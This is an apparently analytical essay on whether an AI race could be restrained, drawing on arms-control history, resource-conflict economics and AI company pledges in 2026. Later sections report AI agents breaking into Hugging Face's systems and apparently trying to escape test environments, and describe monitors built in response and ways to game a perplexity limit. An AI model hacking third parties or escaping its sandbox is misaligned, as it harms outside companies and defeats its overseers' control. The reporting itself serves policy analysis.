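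A companion agreement limited the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads. Satellites could count only the launchers. Both countries responded by putting several warheads on each missile, which moved the competition to what the agreement left out, as had happened with cruisers in the 1920s.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further. The Soviet Union had deployed new missiles aimed at Western Europe, and the United States had answered with missiles that could hit Soviet targets within minutes. The treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 of them. Inspectors visited bases and watched factory gates. Banning the whole class made their work easier, since finding even one missile would prove a violation.

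American negotiators had proposed such a ban in 1981 without success. The main change was Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. He wanted to spend less on weapons and accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. Better monitoring technology would not have produced the treaty without him. But he couldn't bind his successors. The United States accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile and left the treaty in 2019. By then China, which had never joined, had many missiles of the banned kind.

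### A secret weapons programme under a treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and production of germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug company and employed tens of thousands of people at its peak. Some of its scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

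In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, about 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

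The Convention shows that a promise offers little protection when cheating is easy to hide, but also that hidden cheating can be exposed. Satellites and intelligence reports had left room for doubt, and one insider removed most of it. That supports including whistleblowers in any scheme for monitoring AI, but they may come forward slowly. A state that waited 14 years to learn of a rival's secret AI project would almost certainly learn too late.

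### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

AI develops much faster than any of these technologies. A battleship took years to build, so a rival could count the hulls under construction and respond. For a long time Britain did not need to respond quickly, because its yards could build faster than anyone else's. The panic of 1909 came when the Admiralty began to doubt this. A state that can catch up quickly has less reason to act on rumours, and this should also be true of AI. But the developer in the earlier example could finish its largest permitted training run in 145 days, which is less time than the British cabinet and Parliament might need to debate a budget.

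Commercial use is an even greater obstacle. Battleships earned nothing, so the Washington treaty saved every signatory money. *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, an overview by the Japanese official archive JACAR, mentions the financial burden on Japan. Signatories to a limit on AI would forgo medicines, profits and growth. Among the historical cases, control failed in the two with the most civilian uses, atomic energy and biology. Drexler's abundance makes a limit on AI itself harder to accept, but it should make a limit on weapons easier, since a rich country gives up little by forgoing drones it doesn't need.

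Private companies also took part in the naval race, but governments were their main customers for warships and could end the work by cancelling orders. AI companies sell to the public and often build a system before any government asks for it. Companies may also profit from the warnings they give governments, which makes their information harder to trust. In 1906 H. H. Mulliner, who managed a British arms company, warned the government that Krupp was expanding. He was right, but his company stood to gain from the alarm, and a naval official asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". Governments might likewise seek independent confirmation when AI companies warn them about the Chinese threat. A company's interest in such warnings doesn't mean that it causes wars. J. A. Hobson made the argument that arms companies do so famous in 1902, but he later repudiated it, as a commentary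 in War on the Rocks notes.

Daley points out that a data centre is easy to see but hard to interpret. The same was true of German shipyards in 1909, which Britain could watch without knowing what the German navy had ordered. A government that counts a rival's chips may therefore learn how dangerous the rival could be without learning whether it is a threat.

Past technological leads were usually short. When Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, the ship made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own, so Germany could compete from a nearly equal start. The American atomic monopoly lasted four years. AI models are easier to copy than battleships or atomic bombs. But AI, unlike a battleship, can help build its successor. If that effect is strong enough, a lead in AI may last longer than these cases suggest.

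Past arms races are less useful for judging whether AI could make everyone safe through better defences. The superpowers agreed to restrict missile defences because partial ones were dangerous. The ban on Pacific fortifications did favour the defender, but it worked by limiting what each side could build, and it lapsed with the rest of the treaty. None of these rivals became secure by building overwhelming defences together, as Drexler proposes. That doesn't make it impossible, since none of them had anything like the implementation capacity he expects AI to provide.

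### Could an AI race be benign?

The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito argued that some arms races can keep the peace, because two countries that build up their arsenals can each become able to retaliate whatever the other does. *Arms Races and War Initiation* replies that this result depends on doubtful assumptions about how a nuclear war would start, and that a stable peace is unlikely under most of the alternative models it considers.

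The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in a 1958 essay, reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *End of the Arms Race* (1987), that an arms race can be a substitute for war as well as a prelude to it. He thought the greater danger came from races to build more weapons rather than better ones, because they demand ever greater sacrifices from the public until one side prefers to fight. Races to build better weapons, he wrote, mainly occupy scientists and engineers, and each new invention gives the side that is behind another chance. The Cold War fits this view fairly well, though it is only one case and includes the Cuban missile crisis.

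An AI race looks like a race in quality at first, since rivals compete to make better models, though it also takes huge numbers of chips and power stations. Once AI can run factories, the race could become one of quantity, with millions of drones on each side, and Huntington's reason for optimism would then no longer apply.

The benign view also assumes that weapons stay under control until somebody decides to use them. That was true of battleships, but Katzke and Futerman warn that it may not be true of a superintelligence built in a hurry.

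## What do past resource booms show?

Drexler's argument concerns wealth more than weapons, so resource booms may be a closer precedent than arms races. A gold strike or a jump in the oil price can make a region much richer within a few years. Some booms have led to orderly sharing and others to conquest and massacre.

### Two opposite effects

A resource boom can reduce violence because people who earn more have more to lose by fighting, but it can also increase violence because there is more to steal. Economists call these the opportunity cost effect and the rapacity effect. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2013) found both in Colombia's civil war.

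"Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict" compares violence in more than 950 Colombian municipalities from 1988 to 2005, focusing on coffee, which takes many workers to produce, and oil, which takes few. World prices for both moved mostly for reasons unrelated to fighting in any particular Colombian town, which makes it easier to tell cause from effect. Between 1997 and 2003 the price of coffee fell by 68%. As a result, the average coffee-growing municipality had 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more attacks by right-wing paramilitaries, 22% more clashes and 14% more deaths than other places. Wages and working hours there also fell, so armed groups could recruit more cheaply. Higher oil prices, by contrast, increased violence. The price of oil rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, which increased paramilitary attacks by 14% in the average oil-producing municipality.

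Armed groups wanted the oil money itself. In an earlier draft, Dube and Vargas (2008) mention a pipeline with so many holes drilled by thieves that people called it "the flute", and six oil towns where the mayor gave a paramilitary group control of over half the town's budget. Sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco followed the same pattern as coffee, and coal and gold followed that of oil.

The draft explains the difference with a simple model. Workers move between honest jobs and robbery until both pay the same, so the number of robbers depends on the ratio of capital income to wages, not on total wealth. In an economy of 100 workers, suppose that capital earns as much as 50 workers do, four people live by robbery, and the share of output they steal grows with the square root of their number. Doubling only the return on capital then raises the number of robbers to about seven. Doubling only wages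 lowers it to about three, and doubling both leaves it at four.

The effects look weaker at the national level. *Economic Shocks and Conflict* (Bazzi and Blattman, 2014) found that changes in export prices had no effect on whether new conflicts began, even when the changes were large and the country was at high risk. Rising prices did make existing wars slightly shorter and less deadly, perhaps because governments could afford better armies and fewer people wanted to fight.

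National figures can hide opposite local effects, since a coffee boom might reduce violence in coffee-growing areas while an oil boom increases it in oil-producing ones. The result also depends on how economists build the price index. With a different index, the same data show that falling prices can start civil wars, especially when the exports are farm goods, while changes in oil, gas and metal prices have no clear effect. So the opportunity cost effect has somewhat better support at the national level, which favours Drexler, but only for booms that raise ordinary people's earnings.

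### Do states fight over oil?

Location affects whether oil is worth fighting over. In *The geography of interstate resource wars*, Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2015) expect conflict to be more likely when only one of two neighbours has oil, when the oil is near the border, or when both have oil but one side's is closer to the border. For example, countries A and B might have even chances of winning a war that would move the border 50 kilometres into the loser's territory. If each has an oilfield within 50 kilometres of the border, each is as likely to lose a field as to gain one. If only B has a field there, A gains half a field on average and has no oil at risk. Caselli and colleagues measured distances from oilfields to borders and found that the presence and location of oil helped predict conflicts between states after the Second World War.

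Owning oil can also make a state more aggressive. *Oil and Revolutionary Governments* (Colgan, 2010) studied petrostates, defined as countries whose net oil exports brought in at least 10% of GDP. Between 1945 and 2001, they started military disputes, which include threats as well as wars, at a rate 94% higher than other states. They were the target only 30% more often, so neighbours who wanted their oil can't be the main explanation.

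Colgan argues that oil money makes leaders less dependent on their people. Saddam Hussein, for example, stayed in power after a damaging eight-year war with Iran and then a defeat in Kuwait. Oil also gives leaders a reason to avoid war, which interrupts sales and can lead rivals to freeze their foreign assets. Oil alone had little or no effect on how often states started disputes, but petrostates with revolutionary governments were more than three times as likely as other states to start one. Their leaders had often risen by taking risks and had removed the institutions that might restrain them. But Colgan's data include only 125 years of revolutionary rule in petrostates in total, so a few countries, such as Iraq and Libya, may account for much of the result.

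Outright wars to seize oil are very rare. Meierding's *The Oil Wars Myth* examines a century of conflict between states and argues that four risks deter them from fighting for oil. An invasion can wreck the wells, the local population may resist, other countries may retaliate, and oil companies may refuse to invest in conquered land. The book's conclusion, *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, finds only one case in which a state started a major conflict to get oil, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Germany and Japan fought for oil during the Second World War, but they had started their wars for other reasons. The remaining cases, fewer than twenty, were minor clashes. States avoided oil wars whether a barrel cost less than $10 or more than $145, mainly because buying oil was easier than conquering it.

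Meierding's account partly supports Drexler, because it shows that states can leave an extremely valuable prize alone. But in this account, they do so because seizing it is expensive and they can trade for it instead, not because they already have enough. Meierding adds in the conclusion that a belief in oil wars could become self-fulfilling if governments that expected such wars began to hoard supplies and restrict trade. Beliefs about an AI race could become self-fulfilling in the same way.

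American policy in Venezuela is a recent case that fits the argument poorly. In January 2026 American forces captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours President Trump made clear that the operation was partly about controlling Venezuela's oil (Michigan Public, *Trump wants U.S. oil companies in Venezuela*, 2026). His administration then said it would control the country's oil sales indefinitely (Hill, Iversen and Hart, *Oil, Power, and the Climate Stakes of the U.S. Move in Venezuela*, 2026). Imran Khalid's commentary *Washington's Venezuela Model Is Regime Change with an Invoice* (2026) describes a later 25-year deal with the interim government, covering a fifth of the country's reserves.

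Meierding treats regime change separately from conquest, so this doesn't strictly contradict the book, but it suggests that a much stronger state can gain control of oil without paying for a long occupation. Investment was still an obstacle because Trump needed American companies to spend billions of dollars repairing the wells and pipelines.

### The North Sea, the Atacama and California

In 1965 Britain and Norway divided the seabed between them along a line midway between their coasts. Neither government knew which side would prove richer, because drillers didn't find Norway's first giant oilfield, Ekofisk, until four years later. West Germany rejected the same midway rule in its dispute with Denmark and the Netherlands, because its coast curves inwards and the rule would have left it very little. The three countries went to the International Court of Justice, which decided in 1969 that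 the rule did not bind West Germany, and they then negotiated a larger German share. When the Frigg gas field turned out to lie across the British–Norwegian line, Britain and Norway agreed to treat it as one field and gave Norway about 61% of the gas.

Britain was far stronger than Norway, so equal strength can't explain why they didn't fight over North Sea oil. Both were democracies and NATO allies, and an oil company was unlikely to build an expensive platform in waters that two navies were fighting over. Being allies was not enough alone to prevent clashes. In the same period, Britain and Iceland, also NATO allies, had ships ram each other in a dispute over cod-fishing rights.

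Bolivia and Chile also had an agreement over the nitrate deposits of the Atacama Desert. Nitrate was in demand for fertiliser and explosives. A treaty of 1874 fixed the border and barred Bolivia from raising taxes on Chilean companies there for 25 years. In 1878 Bolivia imposed a new tax on a Chilean nitrate company anyway, and later moved to seize its property. Chilean troops landed at the port of Antofagasta in February 1879, starting the War of the Pacific. Peru, Bolivia's secret ally, soon entered the war. Chile won and took Bolivia's entire coast, along with Peru's richest nitrate province.

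The claims in the Atacama were fairly clear, but nobody could enforce them. Seizing the territory was also unusually practical. Chile had the stronger navy after capturing Peru's best warship, and most people in Antofagasta were already Chilean, so an occupying army faced little resistance. The nitrate works could keep producing under Chilean control, and taxes on them became one of the Chilean government's main sources of income.

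The California Gold Rush involved both sharing and seizure in the same area. When it began in 1848, no law settled who could mine where, so the miners made their own rules. Camps held meetings that limited the size of each claim, required the holder to keep working it, and settled disputes. Many miners carried guns, and few could dominate their neighbours. Fighting also took time away from mining, a simple example of the opportunity cost effect.

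These rules protected only the people the miners accepted as equals. In 1850 the state imposed a heavy monthly tax on foreign miners. Native Californians suffered far worse. Settlers, soldiers and state-funded militias killed many thousands of them and took their land. Disease, hunger and forced labour killed many more. Their population fell from about 150,000 before the rush to about 30,000 by 1870. A state law barred courts from convicting a white person on the testimony of a Native witness. The United States Senate refused to ratify 18 treaties that would have reserved land for Native communities.

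### Industrialisation and conquest

Industrialisation is the closest precedent for AI, because its wealth came from a greater ability to make things. It made Britain and then its imitators richer than any earlier society, but they still wanted other people's land. Steamships could carry troops up rivers, quinine protected them from malaria, and machine guns let small forces defeat large ones. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army killed about 10,000 men and lost about 50. European states controlled roughly a tenth of Africa in the 1870s and almost all of it by 1914.

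Drexler's argument requires leaders to face the whole gain in a single decision, and he could point out that industrial growth was too slow for that. This is a good reason not to treat empire as a direct test of his argument. But the technology that made the leaders richer also made conquest easier, and faster growth might not solve that problem.

Diminishing returns to wealth give weak countries little protection when new weapons make conquest much less expensive. A state with 1 unit of wealth would not spend 0.2 to seize a territory worth 0.1. If it grows to 10 units and new weapons cut the expense to 0.002, it profits from the seizure, even if the extra wealth means little to it. A rich state's caution protects a weaker one only if seizure would put something the rich state values at risk.

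Industry also raised the value of some distant places, such as the nitrate desert. AI could do the same for copper deposits, sunny land for solar power, or sites in space. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars states from claiming territory in space but doesn't make clear who owns the materials they extract. The North Sea example suggests that states should settle such questions before anyone knows where the best sites are.

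### Would AI wealth be worth seizing?

An invader would currently struggle to capture another country's AI industry intact. Taiwan's chip factories depend on foreign machines, materials and software, and on engineers who could flee or refuse to work. An invasion would probably destroy much of the island's value. The obstacles Meierding describes to seizing oil therefore apply even more strongly to chips, although a state might still invade to deny chips to a rival.

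Vast implementation capacity could remove several of those deterrents. An invader with enough robots could rebuild wrecked factories in weeks, replace the local workforce, and do without foreign investors. Surveillance and armed drones might let it occupy a country with few soldiers. Retaliation by other states would then be the main deterrent left. The United States and China could each retaliate with nuclear weapons, so their relations might resemble those among the armed miners. A country with valuable land but no nuclear weapons and little AI would have to rely on allies, or on defences that its stronger neighbours could not overcome.

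Agreed claims would help such a country only if someone would enforce them. Norway could trust Britain to respect their North Sea boundary because Britain had much to lose by violating it, including an ally and investors' confidence. A state that could build anything at home might not need allies or investors, so it might have less reason to respect a boundary.

### The intelligence curse

Leaders' restraint also depends on whom they answer to. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine compare advanced AI to oil in countries where the government lives on oil revenue and neglects its people. Most modern governments need healthy, educated citizens to do the work and pay taxes. If AI did nearly all the work, governments and companies would lose much of their reason to invest in people, and people would lose bargaining power. Drago and Laine expect this to break the social contract,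 the understanding that those in power provide for people whose work they need.

They mainly address how a country treats its own citizens, but Colgan's findings suggest a danger to other countries as well. A ruler who doesn't need taxpayers or soldiers can survive an unpopular war. If Colgan is right, AI wealth would be most dangerous in the hands of leaders who already wanted to overturn the existing order, and might make little difference under cautious ones.

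The robbery model gives a second reason for concern. If AI doubled the return on capital and halved wages, the number of robbers in the earlier example would rise from four to 16, even if the country as a whole became richer. But the model assumes that robbery takes human labour. If machines did the guarding, poor people might have a strong motive to rebel and almost no chance of success. If machines also did the robbing, wages would no longer predict the level of violence.

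Norway remained a democracy with generous public services after finding oil, so a resource curse isn't inevitable. But it already had strong courts, parties and unions. Its citizens also kept their jobs and could still strike, whereas strikes might not be effective in an economy run by AI. Drago and Laine want to strengthen institutions before AI runs the economy, spread AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and develop safety technology that averts catastrophe without requiring central control.

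Wider access to AI would make people within a country more equal in strength, which helped the Californian miners keep their agreements. It could also give more people the means to attack. Leaders who answer to voters are not always peaceful, either. Britain's Parliament answered to voters throughout the conquest of Africa, but those voters did not include the Africans being conquered.

### Wealth that can be copied

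The main difference between AI and resources like oil and gold is that people make AI and can copy it. Two countries can run copies of the same model, whereas they can't burn the same barrel of oil. If a thief copies a model, the owner still has a working original, and the leading country can give a model away and keep using it. This should make AI much easier to share than nitrate or gold. But the leading country loses its lead when it shares, so a government that valued AI mainly for power over others would guard it as closely as it would a mine.

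Industrial knowledge was also easy to copy, and attempts to contain it failed. Britain banned skilled craftsmen from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843. Samuel Slater nevertheless left for America in 1789, having memorised the design of cotton-spinning machines. Within a few generations, the United States and Germany had overtaken British industry. Japan had no modern industry when American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s. By 1905 it had copied enough to avoid colonisation, begun taking colonies of its own, and defeated Russia.

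Japan could protect itself by copying because it had about fifty years to catch up. If the amount of machinery doubled every year after AGI, as the estimate published by Forethought suggests it might, a country five years behind would face a rival with 32 times as much. Stealing an AI model would give that country the designs immediately, but it would still have to build the factories.

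## Would competing AI companies restrain themselves?

Private companies train nearly all the leading AI models, so one country's lead over another in AI begins as a lead by its companies. If the leading companies slowed down together, governments would have more time to negotiate before either country gained a large lead.

### How companies differ from states

In Fearon's account, a declining state may attack a rising one because nothing holds the rising state to its promises. Competing AI companies are in a different position because they can't bomb each other's data centres and courts will enforce their contracts. A rising company could sell part of its future profits to a declining one today and be legally bound to pay.

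Contracts like this could change the companies' incentives. In the earlier example based on the RAND model, first place was worth 100 and second place 20, which made accelerating worth 16 to each side. The shared cost was 10, so both accelerated. If each company owned a fifth of the other, the winner would end up with 84 and the loser with 36. Accelerating would then be worth 9.6, and each company would do better to hold back if it expected the other to. Some such ties already exist. For example, Google owns part of Anthropic.

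But American antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict their output, because cartels raise prices that way. A court might see an agreement to develop AI more slowly as much the same, even if its purpose was safety.

Companies also have less reason than states to fear a disaster, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion would earn an extra $50 billion by racing, with a 1% risk of a disaster that destroyed the company and did $20 trillion of damage to everyone else. The company's expected loss is $10 billion, so racing looks profitable to it even though the public's expected loss is $200 billion.

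Investors and customers mostly reward speed. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing trillion-dollar share offerings, and that each risks losing customers to a more capable competitor if it slows down too much. The two companies also have a personal history, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (Murgia, 2026) blames the deep split between the companies for a race-like dynamic.

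It is harder to say whether staff would favour restraint. Many own shares and like working on the best models, but some object strongly to the race. According to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026), researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought both companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%.

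### When AI does AI research

A company's lead may become more valuable as AI takes over the work of improving AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had done less work in total than the humans. OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

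These figures don't mean that research had become four times as fast. People had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and agents did very little high-level planning. But their success rates generally rose between January and July, and staff found them especially good at fixing problems in the company's research infrastructure. Attendance fell at several teams' help sessions for researchers, and one team stopped holding them.

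OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck in research. If agents did 80% of the work ten times as fast and people did the other 20% at the old speed, research as a whole would be about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the agents finished their part instantly, research would be only five times as fast. Computing power is another limit, because researchers have to test their ideas on expensive chips.

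Even so, a moderate speed-up makes a lead worth more. A company three months behind has to repeat what the leader did in the last three months. If AI made research four times as fast at both companies, the follower might still be three months behind, but those months would contain a year's work at the old pace. The gap in months would also grow if the leader kept its best model for its own researchers. In September OpenAI had an unreleased model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, the best one it sold.

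This strengthens the motive to race, because first place becomes more valuable while second place may not. It also makes companies more secretive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold anything that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict in arms control, where evidence that would reassure a rival could also help that rival.

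As a partial remedy, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have.

### Promises made in advance

OpenAI tried to address the danger of a close race in its 2018 charter. The company promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. If every developer made and kept this promise, the race would end in something like a merger just when cutting corners was most dangerous.

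However, OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safe enough and close enough to AGI. By September 2026, its leaders were openly talking about the arrival of AGI, and the media scholar Dave Karpf judged that Anthropic was winning the race (Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). OpenAI kept competing. In a later statement of principles, OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but it doesn't specify what would trigger this cooperation or promise to stop competing.

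*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any profits that amount to a substantial share of world output, so that a company that won the race would share its gains. The expected cost of signing is low while such profits are unlikely. Suppose a clause took 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of profits between 1% and 10%. With world output at $120 trillion, a company that earned $100 billion would owe nothing, and one that earned $6 trillion would owe about $970 billion.

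A clause like this would spread wealth but only slightly weaken the motive to race. In the RAND example, taking a fifth of the winner's 100 would lower the value of accelerating from 16 to 12, still above the shared cost of 10. Having companies own shares in each other works better because the loser also gains. No leading developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI once had a similar rule that capped investors' returns and directed anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap in 2025 and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company's shares.

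At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, agreed to publish the risks they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. But each company sets its own limits and judges its own compliance. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework also allows it to loosen its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. If other companies followed the same rule, one developer's careless release could lead them all to loosen their requirements.

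In 2023, Anthropic committed not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. TIME reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge, partly because stopping alone would do little good while competitors carried on. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. This fits the finding by Roussel and colleagues that a clear leader is far enough ahead to pause, but it makes caution depend on a company admitting that it is well ahead.

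Both companies did pause some training that summer after their own agents caused harm. Nolan reports that OpenAI paused for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic paused for several weeks after two incidents, one during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

OpenAI's records show that pausing work on one model can do little to reduce the total computing power used for training. On August 7, the company restricted work on Astra because the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the next week, the computing power assigned to Astra in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59%, but the amount assigned to other models rose by 17%, which made up about 85% of the loss. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers found other uses for the chips, much as admirals in the 1920s turned from battleships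 to cruisers.

### Public calls to slow down

These incidents also led more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to sign an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours.

On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). About a week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, and that companies should slow down so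 that work on preventing harm could keep up.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the call for a slowdown. Altman also said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast his company moves (Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026)). Karpf doubted that the industry should police itself, and noted that the call came from the company in front.

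Antitrust law remained an obstacle to companies slowing down together. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about work that one company can do alone, such as better monitoring, but to agree on a joint limit, companies would have to discuss what each would give up.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks without one. Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop products could easily go on to discuss prices and customers. Without any protection, however, an agreement between competitors carries more legal risk than a statement one company makes alone. Company lawyers therefore have good reason to prefer vague, unilateral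 pledges that can be abandoned, even though a firm joint commitment would do more to reassure rivals.

### A limit on what?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic was already taking alone. The company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment, and will now wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Fourteen days is short, but this wait would matter more as research got faster. If AI quadrupled the pace of research, a 14-day wait would hold back work that would previously have taken eight weeks.

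A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but labs would have to prove that safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and defended competition as a source of progress and a check on concentrated power.

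The proposal left out what would make it an agreement. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it gave no first limit, no one to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the rules. Downes (2026) concluded in a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, that the proposal was a fancy way of saying there were no limits. That seems too harsh, because Pachocki had already suggested something to measure.

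His measure was perplexity, a text-prediction score that is lower for better models. A limit would bar companies from training models with perplexity below an agreed level until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. A single number is easier to check than a company's argument that its model is safe.

Companies could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. Because it gives zero probability to a letter that appears in the test, its perplexity is infinite, so it would satisfy any limit. Auditors would spot that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from honest changes in how a company trains its models.

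A more serious difficulty is that a company could obey a limit while its researchers kept finding better training methods. If it did so for a year and then used all the methods within three months, it would make 15 months of progress in three, five times the usual speed. A spy could also steal the methods before the company used them. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain time and create a standard that others could improve. They would prefer it to limit research into better training methods as well.

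Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he pointed out that perplexity reflects only a model's initial training, not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems and carry out tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same perplexity, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of general capability and o3 scored 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

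A limit on perplexity alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had named their environments for this training as a source of that summer's incidents.

Limiting the computing power that companies spend on improving AI would avoid this, but someone would have to define "improving AI". Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to escape it. The safest definition would count everything an AI company does as improving AI, but that would also restrict safety research. They therefore exempt some safety and product work, but in doubtful cases they would rather restrict harmless work than allow useful capability research.

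### Why the companies moved closer

Greater capability seems to have made coordination more attractive. Executives who had raced for years began asking for limits soon after their systems broke into other companies' computers and started doing much of their own companies' research. Fear of losing control explains this change better than abundance does. In the models by Root and by Abraham and colleagues, a loss that falls on everyone can make restraint worthwhile. According to reports that Karpf cites, Anthropic expected to tell investors that it had $30 trillion in potential revenue, but the prospect of that much revenue had not ended the race.

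Self-interest could also explain some of it. A leading company benefits if everyone slows down, and one about to sell shares benefits from looking responsible. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. The pauses are better evidence of sincerity than the essays, because pausing puts a company at a disadvantage. OpenAI describes a further pause in September as having "a real competitive cost".

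The two companies also took similar precautions separately. After the summer's incidents, Nolan reports, OpenAI brought in monitoring tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the work automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks an agent's apparent attempts to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. Neither company had to fall behind its competitors to take these precautions, which probably made them much easier to accept than a limit on capability.

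None of these commitments binds a company that changes its mind. Anthropic can drop its 14-day wait, as it dropped its earlier pledge. If the companies sell shares to the public, investors could sue them over false claims about their safety practices, but a company could still change its policy openly. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree on a method. A binding limit would probably need a law or a government waiver. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared international standards in September.

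### Developers outside the agreement

American officials often cite China as the reason not to slow down. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, predicted that China "will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune (2026)). Both men were predicting China's response to an offer that nobody has made. Chinese developers have accepted some safety commitments. Z.ai signed in Seoul, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set of commitments on testing and security in December 2024 but did not promise to slow down.

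A Chinese developer that stayed out of an American slowdown would gain more the longer it lasted. If the best developer outside the slowdown were eight months behind, Anthropic's six-week delay, copied by every American company, would use up less than a fifth of the American lead. A pause that lasted until someone solved alignment could use up all of it, and the companies would come under heavy pressure to resume well before then.

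Open-weight developers are harder to include because anyone can download their trained models. They can't recall a model after a limit takes effect, and its users can continue reinforcement learning on their own chips. Larsen and colleagues think today's initial training may already be good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, every company that signed a limit on perplexity could comply with it, and someone else could still build that researcher from a model already available online.

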